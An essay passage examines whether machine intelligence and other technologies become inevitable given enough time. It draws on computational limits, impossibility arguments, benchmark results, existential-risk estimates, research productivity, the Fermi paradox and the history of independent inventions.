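In *Universal Limits on Computation* (2004), Krauss and Starkman conclude that no civilisation can process more than about 10¹²⁰ bits in all of its future. The expansion of the universe is accelerating, and if this continues, distant galaxies will pass permanently out of reach, so a civilisation can gather only a finite amount of energy however long it lasts. The acceleration also sets a minimum temperature, just above absolute zero, so the energy needed to erase a bit can't keep falling forever. If computing power doubled every 18 months, it would grow by a factor of 10¹²⁰ in 600 years, so this trend must eventually end. If the largest AI training runs kept growing fivefold a year, then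 in about 134 years a single run would need more than 10¹²⁰ operations.

The physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that living things could think for ever on a finite store of energy by thinking more and more slowly as the universe cooled and hibernating for long periods. According to *The Beginning and the End*, the scheme fails if the universe's expansion keeps accelerating, an objection Krauss and Starkman raised in 2000. Dyson replied that it might still work for analogue computers, which use continuous quantities instead of bits.

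If Krauss and Starkman are right, only a finite number of computational trials is possible. A constant chance of success per trial then doesn't make success certain, because the chances add up to a finite total.

### Twenty watts

None of these limits rules out a machine as intelligent as a person. The human brain evolved within the laws of physics and runs on about 20 watts. At body temperature, Landauer's bound allows about 7 × 10²¹ bit erasures per second on that power. Based on the figures Shulman and Bostrom used for single neurons, an electrically realistic simulation of the brain's 86 billion neurons would take about 10¹⁷ operations per second. Even if each operation erased a thousand bits, 20 watts would be more than 60 times the minimum power needed. Real computers are much less efficient than Landauer's bound allows, but they can also use far more than 20 watts.

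The limits do count against claims of endless growth, because anyone who says that machines will keep doubling their abilities forever has to explain how they will do it with a finite amount of computation. This problem doesn't arise for the weaker claim that machines will match people, or surpass them by a wide margin, because the limit for a one-kilogram computer is more than 30 orders of magnitude above 10¹⁷ operations per second.

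### Can mathematics model a mind?

Physics may permit a machine that engineers will never be able to design. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) defend the thesis of their 2022 book that machine intelligence is impossible. They argue that computers can only run mathematical models, and that these can model a complex system like the brain only partially and for limited purposes. They call a system complex if it evolves, depends on its context, stays out of equilibrium and has no stable set of possible states. They conclude that no program will reproduce intelligence, because intelligence requires the whole system to function.

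The formal part of the argument concerns ergodicity. In an ergodic process, following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Landgrebe and Smith illustrate a non-ergodic process with a bet described by the physicist Ole Peters, which multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. These average 1.05, so the average wealth of a large group grows by 5 per cent a round. But a typical player wins about half the time, and a win and a loss together multiply wealth by 0.9, a fall of about 5 per cent a round. Starting from £100, the expected wealth after 100 rounds is about £13,000, while the typical player has about 50p.

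Developers fit a machine learning model to a sample of data, and its success on that sample reliably predicts later success only if the later data come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human behaviour and its surroundings are non-ergodic, so the later data will always differ and good results in training don't guarantee good results afterwards.

Non-ergodicity can't be the whole obstacle, because Peters's bet is non-ergodic and a few lines of arithmetic describe it exactly. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the bet is too simple to stand for real complex systems, which they think lack recurrent patterns, so the case for impossibility depends on that further claim. The lack of a guarantee that the future will resemble the past also doesn't make failure certain, since people manage without one. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the brain can respond adequately to new situations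 without preparation, and that this ability is what intelligence is. But they are strict materialists, so they agree that a physical system does this, and they still have to show that no artificial system could.

Landgrebe and Smith consider the objection that a computer could simulate the brain directly. The physicist David Deutsch proposed in 1985 that a universal quantum computer can simulate any finite physical system. Landgrebe and Smith answer that this is a conjecture, and that a simulation would need the exact equations and starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, which nobody can obtain. They add that a perfect simulation would only reproduce one course of events and would not predict an open environment. This last point seems irrelevant, since a person's life is also a single course of events and nobody has to predict the world perfectly to be intelligent. The point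 about measurement is much stronger, but it changes the claim to one about limited knowledge or resources. Landgrebe and Smith themselves write that simulation in principle is compatible with "the in-practice unobtainability of relevant models".

Rapaport had made this criticism of their book. He distinguishes an "epistemic cannot" (nobody now knows a mathematical method for modelling complex systems) from a "logical cannot" (no such method can exist). The book asserts the logical version and cites the halting problem as an example of that kind of impossibility, but offers no comparable proof. Its evidence is that existing methods fail and that great physicists, including Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, thought the necessary revolution in mathematics impossible. Rapaport suggests that physicists before Newton and Leibniz might have said the same about the mathematics that physics needed.

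He also denies that a perfect model is necessary. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, but human drivers aren't that reliable either, and a car that had fewer serious accidents than people would be good enough. The book counts even steam engines and computers as systems too complex to model fully, yet engineers build both. It comes closest to a logical argument in claiming that any approximate model of a complex system will drift exponentially away from reality. That is a good reason to distrust long-range predictions, but it doesn't stop a machine from observing the world again every second, as people do.

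Rapaport's reply shows that machine intelligence may depend on knowledge that nobody has yet, but not that anyone will find it. He was himself sceptical of ChatGPT, which he thought only appeared to understand language.

### What the software tests show

Landgrebe and Smith predict that tests built from constantly renewed material will show that machines can't cope with sequences of words or symbols that were absent from their training data. Taken literally, this is already false, because almost any long question that a chatbot answers is a sequence nobody has written before. They may mean new kinds of situations, which is more plausible, but then the prediction needs some measure of how new a situation has to be.

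Landgrebe and Smith's main evidence comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems on which the best systems had scored about 80 per cent. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting results on the benchmark. It had audited 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. It also found that models from several developers could reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory. Memorised solutions make scores too high, as Landgrebe and Smith say, but some of the flawed tests rejected correct solutions, which makes scores too low.

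On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set designed to limit memorisation, leading models scored only about 23 per cent when it came out in 2025. Landgrebe and Smith grant that some of the drop reflects harder problems. That December, OpenAI reported 55.6 per cent for GPT-5.2, though a developer's report on its own model deserves some caution. If models were permanently unable to handle unfamiliar problems, we would not expect such a rise. Landgrebe and Smith concede that faults in a test can't show that an ability is absent, and that models keep making measurable progress on tests that resist contamination.

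### Is human behaviour too hard to learn?

Landgrebe and Smith have no mathematical proof, but van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to have one for a related conclusion. They accept that thinking may be a form of computation and that a human-like machine is possible in principle. But they claim that learning human-like behaviour from data is *intractable*, meaning that as situations become more complex, the time and data required grow so fast that nobody could ever supply them. If the proof works, this obstacle applies to every learning method, including those nobody has invented yet.

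The proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can draw as many error-free examples as she likes of a situation paired with something a person might do in it. Using any learning method, she has to find a program, no longer than some fixed length, that behaves acceptably slightly more often than chance. If a quarter of all possible behaviours were acceptable in each situation, for instance, a program that chose at random would succeed 25 per cent of the time, and hers would have to do slightly better. Such a program is sure to exist, and she needs only a non-negligible chance of finding one.

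Van Rooij and colleagues use an artificial puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance to show that she can't do this efficiently. The solver gets strings of 0s and 1s, each labelled 0 or 1, and a guarantee that either a short, fast program predicts every label correctly or no program of that length does noticeably better than a coin toss. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that deciding which is true is NP-hard, and most computer scientists believe that NP-hard problems have no efficient general solution.

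Suppose Dr Ingenia had an efficient learning method. Somebody could feed it the labelled strings, with strings as situations and labels as behaviours, and test the resulting program on fresh examples. If the program beat chance, a perfect predictor must exist, whereas if repeated attempts never produced a program that beat chance, there is almost certainly no perfect predictor. The method would solve Perfect-vs-Chance efficiently, which is supposed to be impossible, so van Rooij and colleagues conclude that Dr Ingenia can't have such a method.

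Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, disputes the step that replaces human behaviour with Hirahara's strings, because a method that learns human behaviour need not work on those strings. The proof works only if Dr Ingenia's method must learn *any* distribution that a computer can efficiently sample from. Human behaviour is one distribution, or a narrow family of them, and is highly structured. People's chess moves follow the rules of chess, for example, and their sentences mostly follow a grammar.

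To show that the argument must be flawed, Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would also show that learning to classify those photographs is intractable, yet computers learned to do it more than a decade ago. It would even show that a computer can't learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones. Like Kaznatcheev's result about fitness landscapes, the theorem is about the worst case, which may be irrelevant to human behaviour.

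Repairing the proof would require defining human-like behaviour mathematically, showing that it is hard to learn, and accounting for *inductive biases*, the built-in assumptions that make a learning method good at some problems and bad at others. One possible repair relies on the fact that people can carry out algorithms, including some that nobody could infer from their results. For example, if someone encrypts messages with a secret random key, no learner can predict the output from the messages alone. Guerzhoy objects that leaving out the key makes the problem artificial, and that learning might become easier if the data included the intermediate steps.

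This objection seems decisive against the proof as it stands, but it doesn't prove the opposite. Guerzhoy says that he hasn't shown human behaviour to be learnable, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved machine intelligence inevitable. They argue that anyone who calls success inevitable in practice must have a procedure that provably succeeds in a realistic amount of time. That is a fair demand of people who claim certainty, but a forecaster who gives a probability doesn't need such a procedure.

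The dispute has changed little since. *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (van Rooij and Guest, 2026) relies on the 2024 theorem and says that the Sun will die before machine learning produces human-level AI. It calls existing systems "decoys" that careful tests can easily unmask.

Van Rooij and colleagues infer that existing AI systems fail to meet even the theorem's low bar, which is to behave acceptably slightly more often than chance. But a chatbot's reply is very often one that a person might give, whereas a random string of letters almost never is. Defenders can correctly answer that the theorem is about how the difficulty grows as situations get more complicated, so systems can succeed in simple situations and still fail in complicated ones. For the same reason, though, the theorem doesn't establish how complicated a situation has to be before learning fails, and people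 only ever face situations of limited size.

Tests such as SWE-bench don't settle the matter either, because they reward working software whether or not a person would have written it that way. A machine could match or surpass people at most intellectual tasks and still make mistakes that no person would make. It would count as machine intelligence in the sense used here but would fail a strict test of human likeness.

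The theorem lets Dr Ingenia use any method she likes, but it also limits her information about people to examples of what they do. Engineers who copied the wiring of a brain would have information she lacks, so the proof doesn't cover them.

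## How long can the effort last?

Even if nothing rules a technology out, people still have to keep working on it until it arrives. Premise 4 of the argument from enough time, that the periods do not run out, fails if research ever ends for good. The chance of success then depends on how long the technology is likely to take compared with how long the effort is likely to last.

### Two competing hazards

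Suppose that a technology has the same chance *h* of arriving every year, and that the effort to build it has the same chance *e* of ending for good. When both chances are small, we can ignore the possibility that both things happen in one year. Let *P* be the chance that the technology ever arrives. It may arrive this year, with probability *h*. If neither thing happens, which has probability 1 − *h* − *e*, next year begins exactly as this one did, with the same chance *P*. So

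*P* = *h* + (1 − *h* − *e*)*P*,

and therefore

*P* = *h* / (*h* + *e*).

The probability of never is the remainder, *e*/(*h* + *e*).

| Yearly chance of arrival | Chance of ever arriving if the effort never ends | If *e* is 0.02% | If *e* is 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | certain | 99.8% | 98% |
| 1% | certain | 98% | 83% |
| 0.1% | certain | 83% | 33% |
| 0.01% | certain | 33% | 5% |

The possibility that the effort will end affects slow technologies most. The imaginary starship with a hazard of 1 in 10,000 was certain to arrive if the effort never stopped, but with *e* at 0.2 per cent its chance is about 5 per cent. When *h* is much smaller than *e*, cutting *h* to a tenth makes a technology nearly ten times less likely ever to arrive. With endless time, the same cut would only lengthen the wait.

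Successes also come sooner, on average, when the effort can end. If *h* is 0.1 per cent, endless effort takes an average of 1,000 years to succeed. With the same *h* and an *e* of 0.2 per cent, the efforts that succeed take only about 330 years on average, because an effort has usually ended before a later success could occur.

### Ord's one in six

The best-known source for an annual risk near 0.2 per cent is *The Precipice* (2020), in which the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gives a one in six chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. That is equivalent to a constant risk of about 0.18 per cent a year. Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, through extinction, a permanent collapse of civilisation, or a permanent dystopia.

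Natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes contribute almost nothing to his figure. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, an interview with Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), Ord points out that *Homo sapiens* has been around for some 2,000 centuries. If the natural risk had been 1 per cent per century, the chance of surviving that long would have been about 2 in a billion, so the risk must be far lower, and Ord puts it at around 1 in 10,000 per century. The record could be too encouraging because any species that can look back on its past has survived, which is an observation selection effect, but Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Michael Bonsall argued in 2019 that this was unlikely to change the result much.

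Nearly all of the one in six therefore comes from dangers that people create, for which Ord has no comparable record. He gives 1 in 10 to AI that doesn't share human values, 1 in 30 to engineered pandemics, and 1 in 1,000 each to nuclear war and climate change. Most of the rest comes from dangers that nobody has foreseen and from a mixed group that includes nanotechnology. The AI figure combines his estimate of a 50 per cent chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century with a 20 per cent chance that they lose control of the future if they do. His numbers allow for the efforts he expects people to make to reduce the risks.

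For machine intelligence, *e* should exclude the AI risk in Ord's total, because a machine can't cause a catastrophe until somebody has built it. That leaves a risk of roughly 7 per cent per century, or 0.07 per cent a year. Ord gives a 50 per cent chance that such a machine will be built this century, which makes *h* about 0.7 per cent a year. If both rates persisted, the chance of the machine ever being built would be 91 per cent, compared with 79 per cent if we wrongly included the AI risk.

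Ord warns that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low. Michael Aird, in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, found even that margin surprisingly narrow for such a subject. If the total were three times too high or too low, the true figure would be 1 in 18 or 1 in 2. A technology with an *h* of 0.1 per cent would then have a 64 per cent chance of ever arriving at the lower risk, and a 13 per cent chance at the higher. The largest entries in any list like Ord's may also be too high, because when someone ranks many uncertain guesses, the ones that err upwards tend to end up at the top.

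The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, arguing that governments should not use such forecasts. Their objection applies equally to any precise estimate of *e*. We can still work out how the answer changes as *e* changes without trusting any particular estimate.

The philosopher William MacAskill had argued that the risk this century is below 1 per cent, because if humanity may last a million centuries, it would be a remarkable coincidence for ours to be the decisive one. Ord replied in the interview that some events can happen only once, and an early one prevents a later one, so we should expect them to be more likely in earlier centuries. He added that MacAskill's reasoning would make extinction this century almost impossible merely because the future might be long, even though its length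 depends partly on the risk of extinction. This seems right, but showing that MacAskill's argument is too strong doesn't show that one in six is correct. If the risk is 1 per cent per century, the technology with an *h* of 0.1 per cent has a 91 per cent chance of arriving.

In *The Precipice Revisited* (February 2024), Ord gave no new risk estimates because he thought none had changed much. He judged that the risk from climate change had fallen, since emissions were well below the worst projections and scientists had ruled out some of the more extreme warming. He thought the risk from nuclear war had risen after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. For pandemics and AI, he saw some changes that raised the risk and others that lowered it.

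### A danger that passes

The formula assumes that *e* is constant, but Ord doesn't expect it to be. If the risk stayed at one in six per century, humanity would have only a 16 per cent chance of lasting ten centuries. He thinks a period this dangerous can last only "a handful of centuries" before people either succumb or bring the risk down and keep it down.

In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) argues that high estimates of risk tend to weaken the case for reducing it. If the danger stays high forever, people who escape one catastrophe are only exposed to the next, so there is little future to save. Someone who believes that the risk is high now and that the future will be very long must therefore also believe that the danger will pass.

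For slow technologies, whether the risk eventually falls matters more than its exact level today. Suppose it stays at one in six per century for three centuries, then falls to Ord's natural level of 1 in 10,000. A technology with an *h* of 0.1 per cent would have a 63 per cent chance of ever arriving, compared with 35 per cent if the risk never falls. For the starship, the chance rises from 5 to 58 per cent. Humanity has a 58 per cent chance of surviving those three centuries, and if it does, almost any technology that people keep working on will eventually arrive.

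### When civilisation recovers

Extinction or a permanent collapse would end human research, but a collapse followed by recovery would only interrupt it. The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of Europe's people without ending European civilisation. Ord says there was no known scientific pathway from an all-out nuclear war with the arsenals of 2020 to human extinction, and no solid account of how such a war would permanently end civilisation. A nuclear war could therefore be among the worst events in history and still add little to *e*.

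Interruptions do lower the odds if the other dangers continue in the meantime. If research goes on during only half of all years, *h* is effectively halved, while asteroids and plagues can strike in any year. With an *h* of 0.1 per cent and an *e* of 0.2 per cent, the chance that the technology ever arrives falls from 33 to 20 per cent. It would fall further if the survivors had lost knowledge or had already used up the most accessible ores and fuels. Ord's total fully counts a permanent dystopia, but *e* would not necessarily include one, because it might fund research generously. His total also leaves out a civilisation that survives but chooses never to develop a technology.

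### Running short of ideas

Research could also continue for ever and achieve less and less. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, treat economic growth as the number of researchers multiplied by their productivity. They found that productivity was falling everywhere they looked, including in agriculture and medicine. Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, now requires more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, report that overall research productivity halves roughly every 13 years.

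Growth has continued because the rising number of researchers has made up for the fall in their productivity. If productivity kept halving every 13 years, keeping growth steady for another century would take about 200 times as many researchers. The world has around nine million now, so it would need nearly two billion.

Charles Jones, one of the paper's authors, considered the opposite case in *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022). In many rich countries women have fewer than two children on average, so the world's population may eventually shrink, and the number of researchers with it. In his model, a stock of knowledge *A* grows each year at a rate proportional to

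*S* / *A*ᵝ,

where *S* is the number of researchers and *β* measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If *β* is 3, about what Bloom and colleagues estimated for the American economy, doubling the stock of knowledge cuts research productivity to an eighth.

Suppose knowledge is initially growing by 2 per cent a year. If the number of researchers rises by 6 per cent a year, that growth continues and knowledge doubles every 35 years. If the number of researchers stays constant, the first doubling takes 117 years and the next more than 900, though knowledge still grows without limit. But if the number of researchers falls by 1 per cent a year, all future research adds up to about 100 times this year's, and knowledge levels off at 1.9 times its present stock. Jones calls this outcome the Empty Planet, because living standards stagnate while the population shrinks towards zero.

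A technology can then fail to arrive even if nobody abandons it. If it has a 1 per cent chance of arriving this year, and that chance falls in proportion to the number of researchers, the chance that it ever arrives is 63 per cent, the same as for the slowly shrinking hazard calculated earlier.

Jones's result depends on the population shrinking indefinitely. People could start having more children, although his model implies that they might do so too late. More people could also go into research. Only about one person in 900 is a researcher, and raising that share tenfold would offset some 230 years of population decline at 1 per cent a year.

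The most important reply is that AI could do the research. If machines can replace human researchers, the number of researchers no longer depends on births, and Jones's limit disappears for most technologies. This reply is circular for machine intelligence itself, since people would have to build it before it could take over their work. But less capable systems can help with research. Ord notes that biologists had determined the structures of about 50,000 proteins when he wrote *The Precipice*, and that the AI system AlphaFold has since provided structures for 200 million.

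Economists disagree about how far such help will raise productivity. Fisher and Severini describe work suggesting that slow innovation in one industry can hold back others that depend on it, so faster research in a few fields may not speed up innovation overall. They also report the economist Daron Acemoglu's view that systems trained on human behaviour may merely reproduce it. AlphaFold is some evidence against a general version of that claim, because it solved a problem biologists couldn't solve at anything like the same scale.

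### Exponential curves and S-curves

The inventor Ray Kurzweil thinks that progress speeds up as each technology helps build the next. As Fisher and Severini explain, he accepts that any single technology follows an S-curve, growing exponentially at first and then levelling off. But he argues that a new technology takes over when an old one slows down, and that each S-curve is steeper than the last, so progress as a whole stays exponential. He calls this the law of accelerating returns and expects it to lead to a merger of human and artificial intelligence in the mid-2040s.

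Theodore Modis, who supplied much of the data for Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, argues that everything that grows under competition eventually reaches a limit. He thinks Kurzweil has mistaken the middle of one large S-curve for an endless exponential. Kurzweil replied that they disagree only about how long growth will take to level off.

The data can't easily show whether growth is following an exponential or an S-curve, because the two start out almost identical. A standard S-curve falls below the matching exponential by a percentage equal to the share of the ceiling already reached. Even at 10 per cent of the ceiling, the gap is only 10 per cent, which is easily lost in historical measurements of something as vague as "progress".

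Neither shape has been reliable for forecasting. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72 per cent, though he warned that the figure was only notional. Internet use in the United States has reached about 92 per cent. A century earlier, the historian Henry Adams extrapolated the growth of coal output, which had been doubling every ten years, and predicted that technological progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. If coal output had kept doubling every ten years, it would have grown nearly 6,000-fold between 1900 and 2025, but it has grown little more than tenfold.

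Kurzweil's law would support premise 3, since accelerating progress should keep the hazards from dwindling. But he has to assume that a successor will always be available when a technology slows down, which is much of what he needs to prove. Modis's view doesn't refute the argument from enough time either, because an S-curve rules out only what lies above its ceiling, and nobody knows how high the ceiling is.

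### Growth in a finite galaxy

Exponential growth must end, and surprisingly soon. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, calculated in *This Can't Go On* (2021) that if the world economy grew by 2 per cent a year for another 8,200 years, it would be about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size. Our galaxy contains fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's. Spreading through space wouldn't help, because even at the speed of light people could get no further than 8,200 light years in that time, and the galaxy is about 100,000 light years across.

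Economic value can grow without using more matter, since a better novel needs no more paper than a worse one. But growth on this scale would require people to get as much value from a single atom as the whole world now produces in several years.

Karnofsky's calculation sets a limit on growth, but research could continue for a very long time after growth ends. A civilisation of constant size could keep a constant number of researchers at work, which is the best that anyone can expect in the very long run. In Jones's model, its knowledge would still grow without limit, but the growth rate would keep falling. If the chance of a given invention fell in proportion to that rate, it would shrink roughly as 1/*t*. That decline is slow enough that the invention would still be certain if the effort never ended, but it would not be certain with any constant *e* above zero.

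### Evidence from a silent sky

If time were enough for every possible technology, civilisations much older than ours might have built things that we could see from Earth. Astronomers have looked for radio beacons, visiting probes and Dyson spheres, which are arrays of collectors that surround a star and capture most of its light, but they have confirmed none. The puzzle of why there is no confirmed sign of other civilisations is called the Fermi paradox, after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked his colleagues in 1950 where everybody was. The Galaxy's disc is about 10 billion years old, and *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (Jacob Haqq-Misra and Seth Baum, 2009) estimates that spreading across the Galaxy would take between 1 and 100 million years.

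Haqq-Misra and Baum suggest that no civilisation has filled the Galaxy because none can sustain exponential growth. Karnofsky's arithmetic supports the claim that such growth can't be sustained. The claim that this explains why the Galaxy hasn't been filled is harder to defend, because a civilisation that expanded very slowly would still have had time to cross the Galaxy, and only one would have needed to do so.

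Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Ord raise the same difficulty for theories of self-destruction in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018). If 99 per cent of civilisations destroyed themselves, the remaining 1 per cent could still be visible. They suggest instead that there may never have been any other civilisations. People usually estimate the number of civilisations by multiplying the number of stars by several probabilities, such as the chance that a planet is habitable and the chance that life begins there. Using one best guess for each factor hides how uncertain it is.

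"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" gives an invented example in which the number of civilisations in the Galaxy is 100 billion stars multiplied by nine independent factors, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Setting every factor to its average, 0.1, gives 100 civilisations and practically no chance of an empty galaxy. If the factors are drawn at random instead, about one draw in five leaves the Galaxy empty, because a few low values can make the product tiny despite the number of stars. Using ranges that reflect what scientists know, the paper found at least a 53 per cent chance that we are alone in the Galaxy and at least a 39 per cent chance that we are alone in the observable universe.

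On this account, our failure to detect other civilisations is mostly evidence that they rarely begin, so it gives no good reason to be pessimistic about how long ours will last. It also isn't evidence about what old civilisations can do, since there may be none to observe.

In *A Less Terrifying Universe?*, Corbet (2025) proposes that other civilisations exist but that technology levels off not far above ours. He supposes that the Galaxy has a modest number of them, set somewhat arbitrarily at around 100,000, and that none ever makes another leap as large as harnessing electricity. They would have neither the means nor much reason to build Dyson spheres. They might send out probes, but would lose interest after meeting perhaps a hundred neighbours at much the same level. At a thousandth of the speed of light, reaching that many neighbours would take a little under two million years and leave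 most of the Galaxy unexplored.

His evidence for the plateau is thin. He points to a fall in American energy use per person since 1979, signs that Moore's Law is slowing, and research suggesting that papers and patents are becoming less disruptive. These trends cover a few decades, but he needs a limit that holds for millions of years. He also argues that solving the remaining mysteries of physics may have no practical use, since nobody can see what we would build with dark matter. That is a reasonable guess, but we can't rule out uses for discoveries that nobody has made.

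Corbet says the silence would follow naturally if there were very few civilisations, none of them far ahead of us. He rejects this partly because it would make humanity extraordinary, but an observation selection effect weakens that reason, as it weakens the argument from evolution's success. He identifies another weakness in his theory: it requires all civilisations to lose interest in exploring, or to meet enough neighbours to stop one another. A Dyson sphere, a beacon or an alien artefact in the solar system would disprove the theory. Finding none is much weaker evidence for it, especially because several astronomers have argued that searches have covered only a small part of the possibilities.

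We would learn little about machine intelligence even from a confirmed plateau. Corbet's limit mainly concerns energy, and a human brain runs on only 20 watts. A civilisation could have machines as intelligent as its members while using no more power than we do, and astronomers would have no obvious way to distinguish it from one without such machines.

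## Have technologies arrived whenever enough time has passed?

Astronomers have no other civilisations to study, but historians and archaeologists can date many inventions on Earth. The best evidence that some of these inventions were inevitable is that people working independently have often made the same one at about the same time.

### Inventions made twice

Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. For example, at least six men claimed to have invented the electric railway. They asked, "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?" They concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place, and that it doesn't depend on any one inventor.

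Aluminium shows how much a technology's arrival depends on its preconditions. The metal is abundant in the Earth's crust, but it binds so tightly to other elements that chemists first isolated it only in 1825. In 1854 Robert Bunsen and Henri Sainte-Claire Deville each extracted it with an electric current, but batteries made the current too expensive for industry. Practical dynamos, which generate electricity much more cheaply, came into use in the 1870s. On 23 February 1886 Charles Martin Hall obtained small beads of aluminium by passing a current through aluminium oxide dissolved in molten cryolite. The oxide alone melts at over 2,000°C, but dissolving it in cryolite lowers the temperature needed to about 1,000°C. Working independently of Hall, Paul Héroult applied for a French patent on the same process exactly two months later.

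The two inventors found a cheap way to make aluminium 61 years after the metal was first produced, but only about 15 years after practical dynamos appeared. The chance of the invention arriving in any given year was close to zero for most of those 61 years, then rose steeply.

In *What Technology Wants*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly describes a case where secrecy made copying much less likely. During the Second World War, six teams in France, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States each derived the four-factor formula, which physicists used to calculate when a nuclear chain reaction would sustain itself. Four of the six largely ignored it as mere theory. Kelly concludes that the formula was inevitable at that time, but that its exact form and what people did with it were not. He also thinks the incandescent light bulb was inevitable, since 23 people had invented one before Thomas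 Edison, but that a bulb with a tungsten coil was not. It is easier to argue that somebody would have made an invention when the invention is described more loosely.

The sociologist Robert Merton thought that several scientists normally make the same discovery independently. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, called discoveries "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are working on the problem. His 1961 paper, quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, went further and proposed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples". On his view, a discovery made by only one person needs a special explanation. Often the explanation is that other scientists were working towards the same discovery and gave up when they heard that someone had already made it.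 That does happen, but if we can always assume it did, no discovery could count against Merton's claim.

### The apples nobody picks

A list of multiple discoveries leaves out everything that only one person discovered, and no list could include the inventions that nobody made. But we can estimate how many are missing. Merton had collected 264 multiples, of which 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three and 17 had four. The historian Derek de Solla Price pointed out in 1963 that similar numbers would arise if 1,000 people each picked one of 1,000 apples at random, without seeing what the others chose. On average, two people would pick the same apple in 184 cases, three in 61 and four in 15. Another 368 apples would be picked by only one person, and 368 would be picked by nobody.

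If an average of *m* people reach for each apple, the share that nobody picks is e⁻ᵐ, which is 37 per cent when *m* is 1. So the pattern that Merton took as a sign of inevitability also fits a process that misses more than a third of possible discoveries. The share missed falls to 5 per cent when *m* is 3 and is negligible when *m* is 10.

Price's calculation assumes that every apple is equally easy to reach. *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) tested the idea on more than 40 million journal articles. It counted papers as the same discovery if they had independently displaced the same older work in later citations, which is a fairly loose test. The results support Merton's view that discoveries come from the historical context rather than individual genius, but the number of discoverers has a longer tail than his model predicts. Some ideas attract far more people than others.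 If half the apples attracted 1.9 people on average and the other half 0.1, the average would still be one person per apple, but the share that nobody picked would rise from 37 to 53 per cent.

Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews attempts to measure how often two teams have the same idea. In a 1966 survey, more than 60 per cent of American scientists said that somebody else had published their results first at least once. Kelly counts this among the strongest evidence for inevitability. Yet only 1.2 per cent said that it had happened to their current project, from which Clancy infers a chance of about 2.5 per cent per project. That rate is compatible with the 60 per cent figure, because a scientist who completes 40 projects would have a 64 per cent chance of being beaten to publication at least once. Structural biologists deposit their protein models in a shared database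 before publication, which provides a nearly complete record of their discoveries. About 2.9 per cent of those proteins had more than one independent discoverer. Among American patents, at most about 0.02 per cent of successful applications led to a formal dispute over who had invented something first.

If an idea's first discoverer drops it and the chance of someone else publishing it is 2 to 3 per cent a year, the chance that nobody does so within 20 years is between 54 and 67 per cent. Clancy warns that the yearly chance may not stay constant, and that it is higher for ideas whose importance people can see in advance, because more teams pursue them. At 10 per cent a year, the chance of a 20-year gap falls to 12 per cent. So the famous inventions that fill lists of independent discoveries would probably have been made by someone else, while most ordinary papers and patents probably had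 no one else ready to produce them. The ideas most at risk of a long delay are those that turn out to be unexpectedly important.

Kelly admits in *Progression of the Inevitable*, an earlier version of his chapter, that only rerunning history could prove a technology inevitable. The best substitute he offers is comparing continents that had little contact.

### Why nobody farmed in the Ice Age

People began farming independently in several parts of the world, all within the past 11,600 years, during the warm period called the Holocene. People with minds like ours had already lived for tens of thousands of years without farming. *Was Agriculture Impossible during the Pleistocene but Mandatory during the Holocene?* (Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger, 2001) argues that the climate of the last glacial period made farming impossible, and that the Holocene made it compulsory in the long run.

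Greenland's ice shows that glacial temperatures could swing sharply within a decade or two. Off California, sea temperature varied by about 8°C during the glacial period, compared with about 2°C in the Holocene. Even now, bad weather destroys about 10 per cent of a country's crops, and floods and droughts that now come once a century may then have come once a decade. People who came to depend on one or two promising plants would soon have gone hungry. The air also held less carbon dioxide, about 190 parts per million compared with 250 at the start of the Holocene, so plants grew more slowly. Living mainly on plants requires new diets and working habits, and often a new division of labour, and people could hardly have completed those changes before the climate shifted again.

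The history of the Natufians, who lived at the eastern end of the Mediterranean, is close to a test of whether time is enough. During a warm spell that began about 14,500 years ago, they settled in villages and gathered wild wheat and barley. When the cold returned for more than a thousand years, they went back to a mobile life. Their successors started domesticating the same plants once the climate had become stable.

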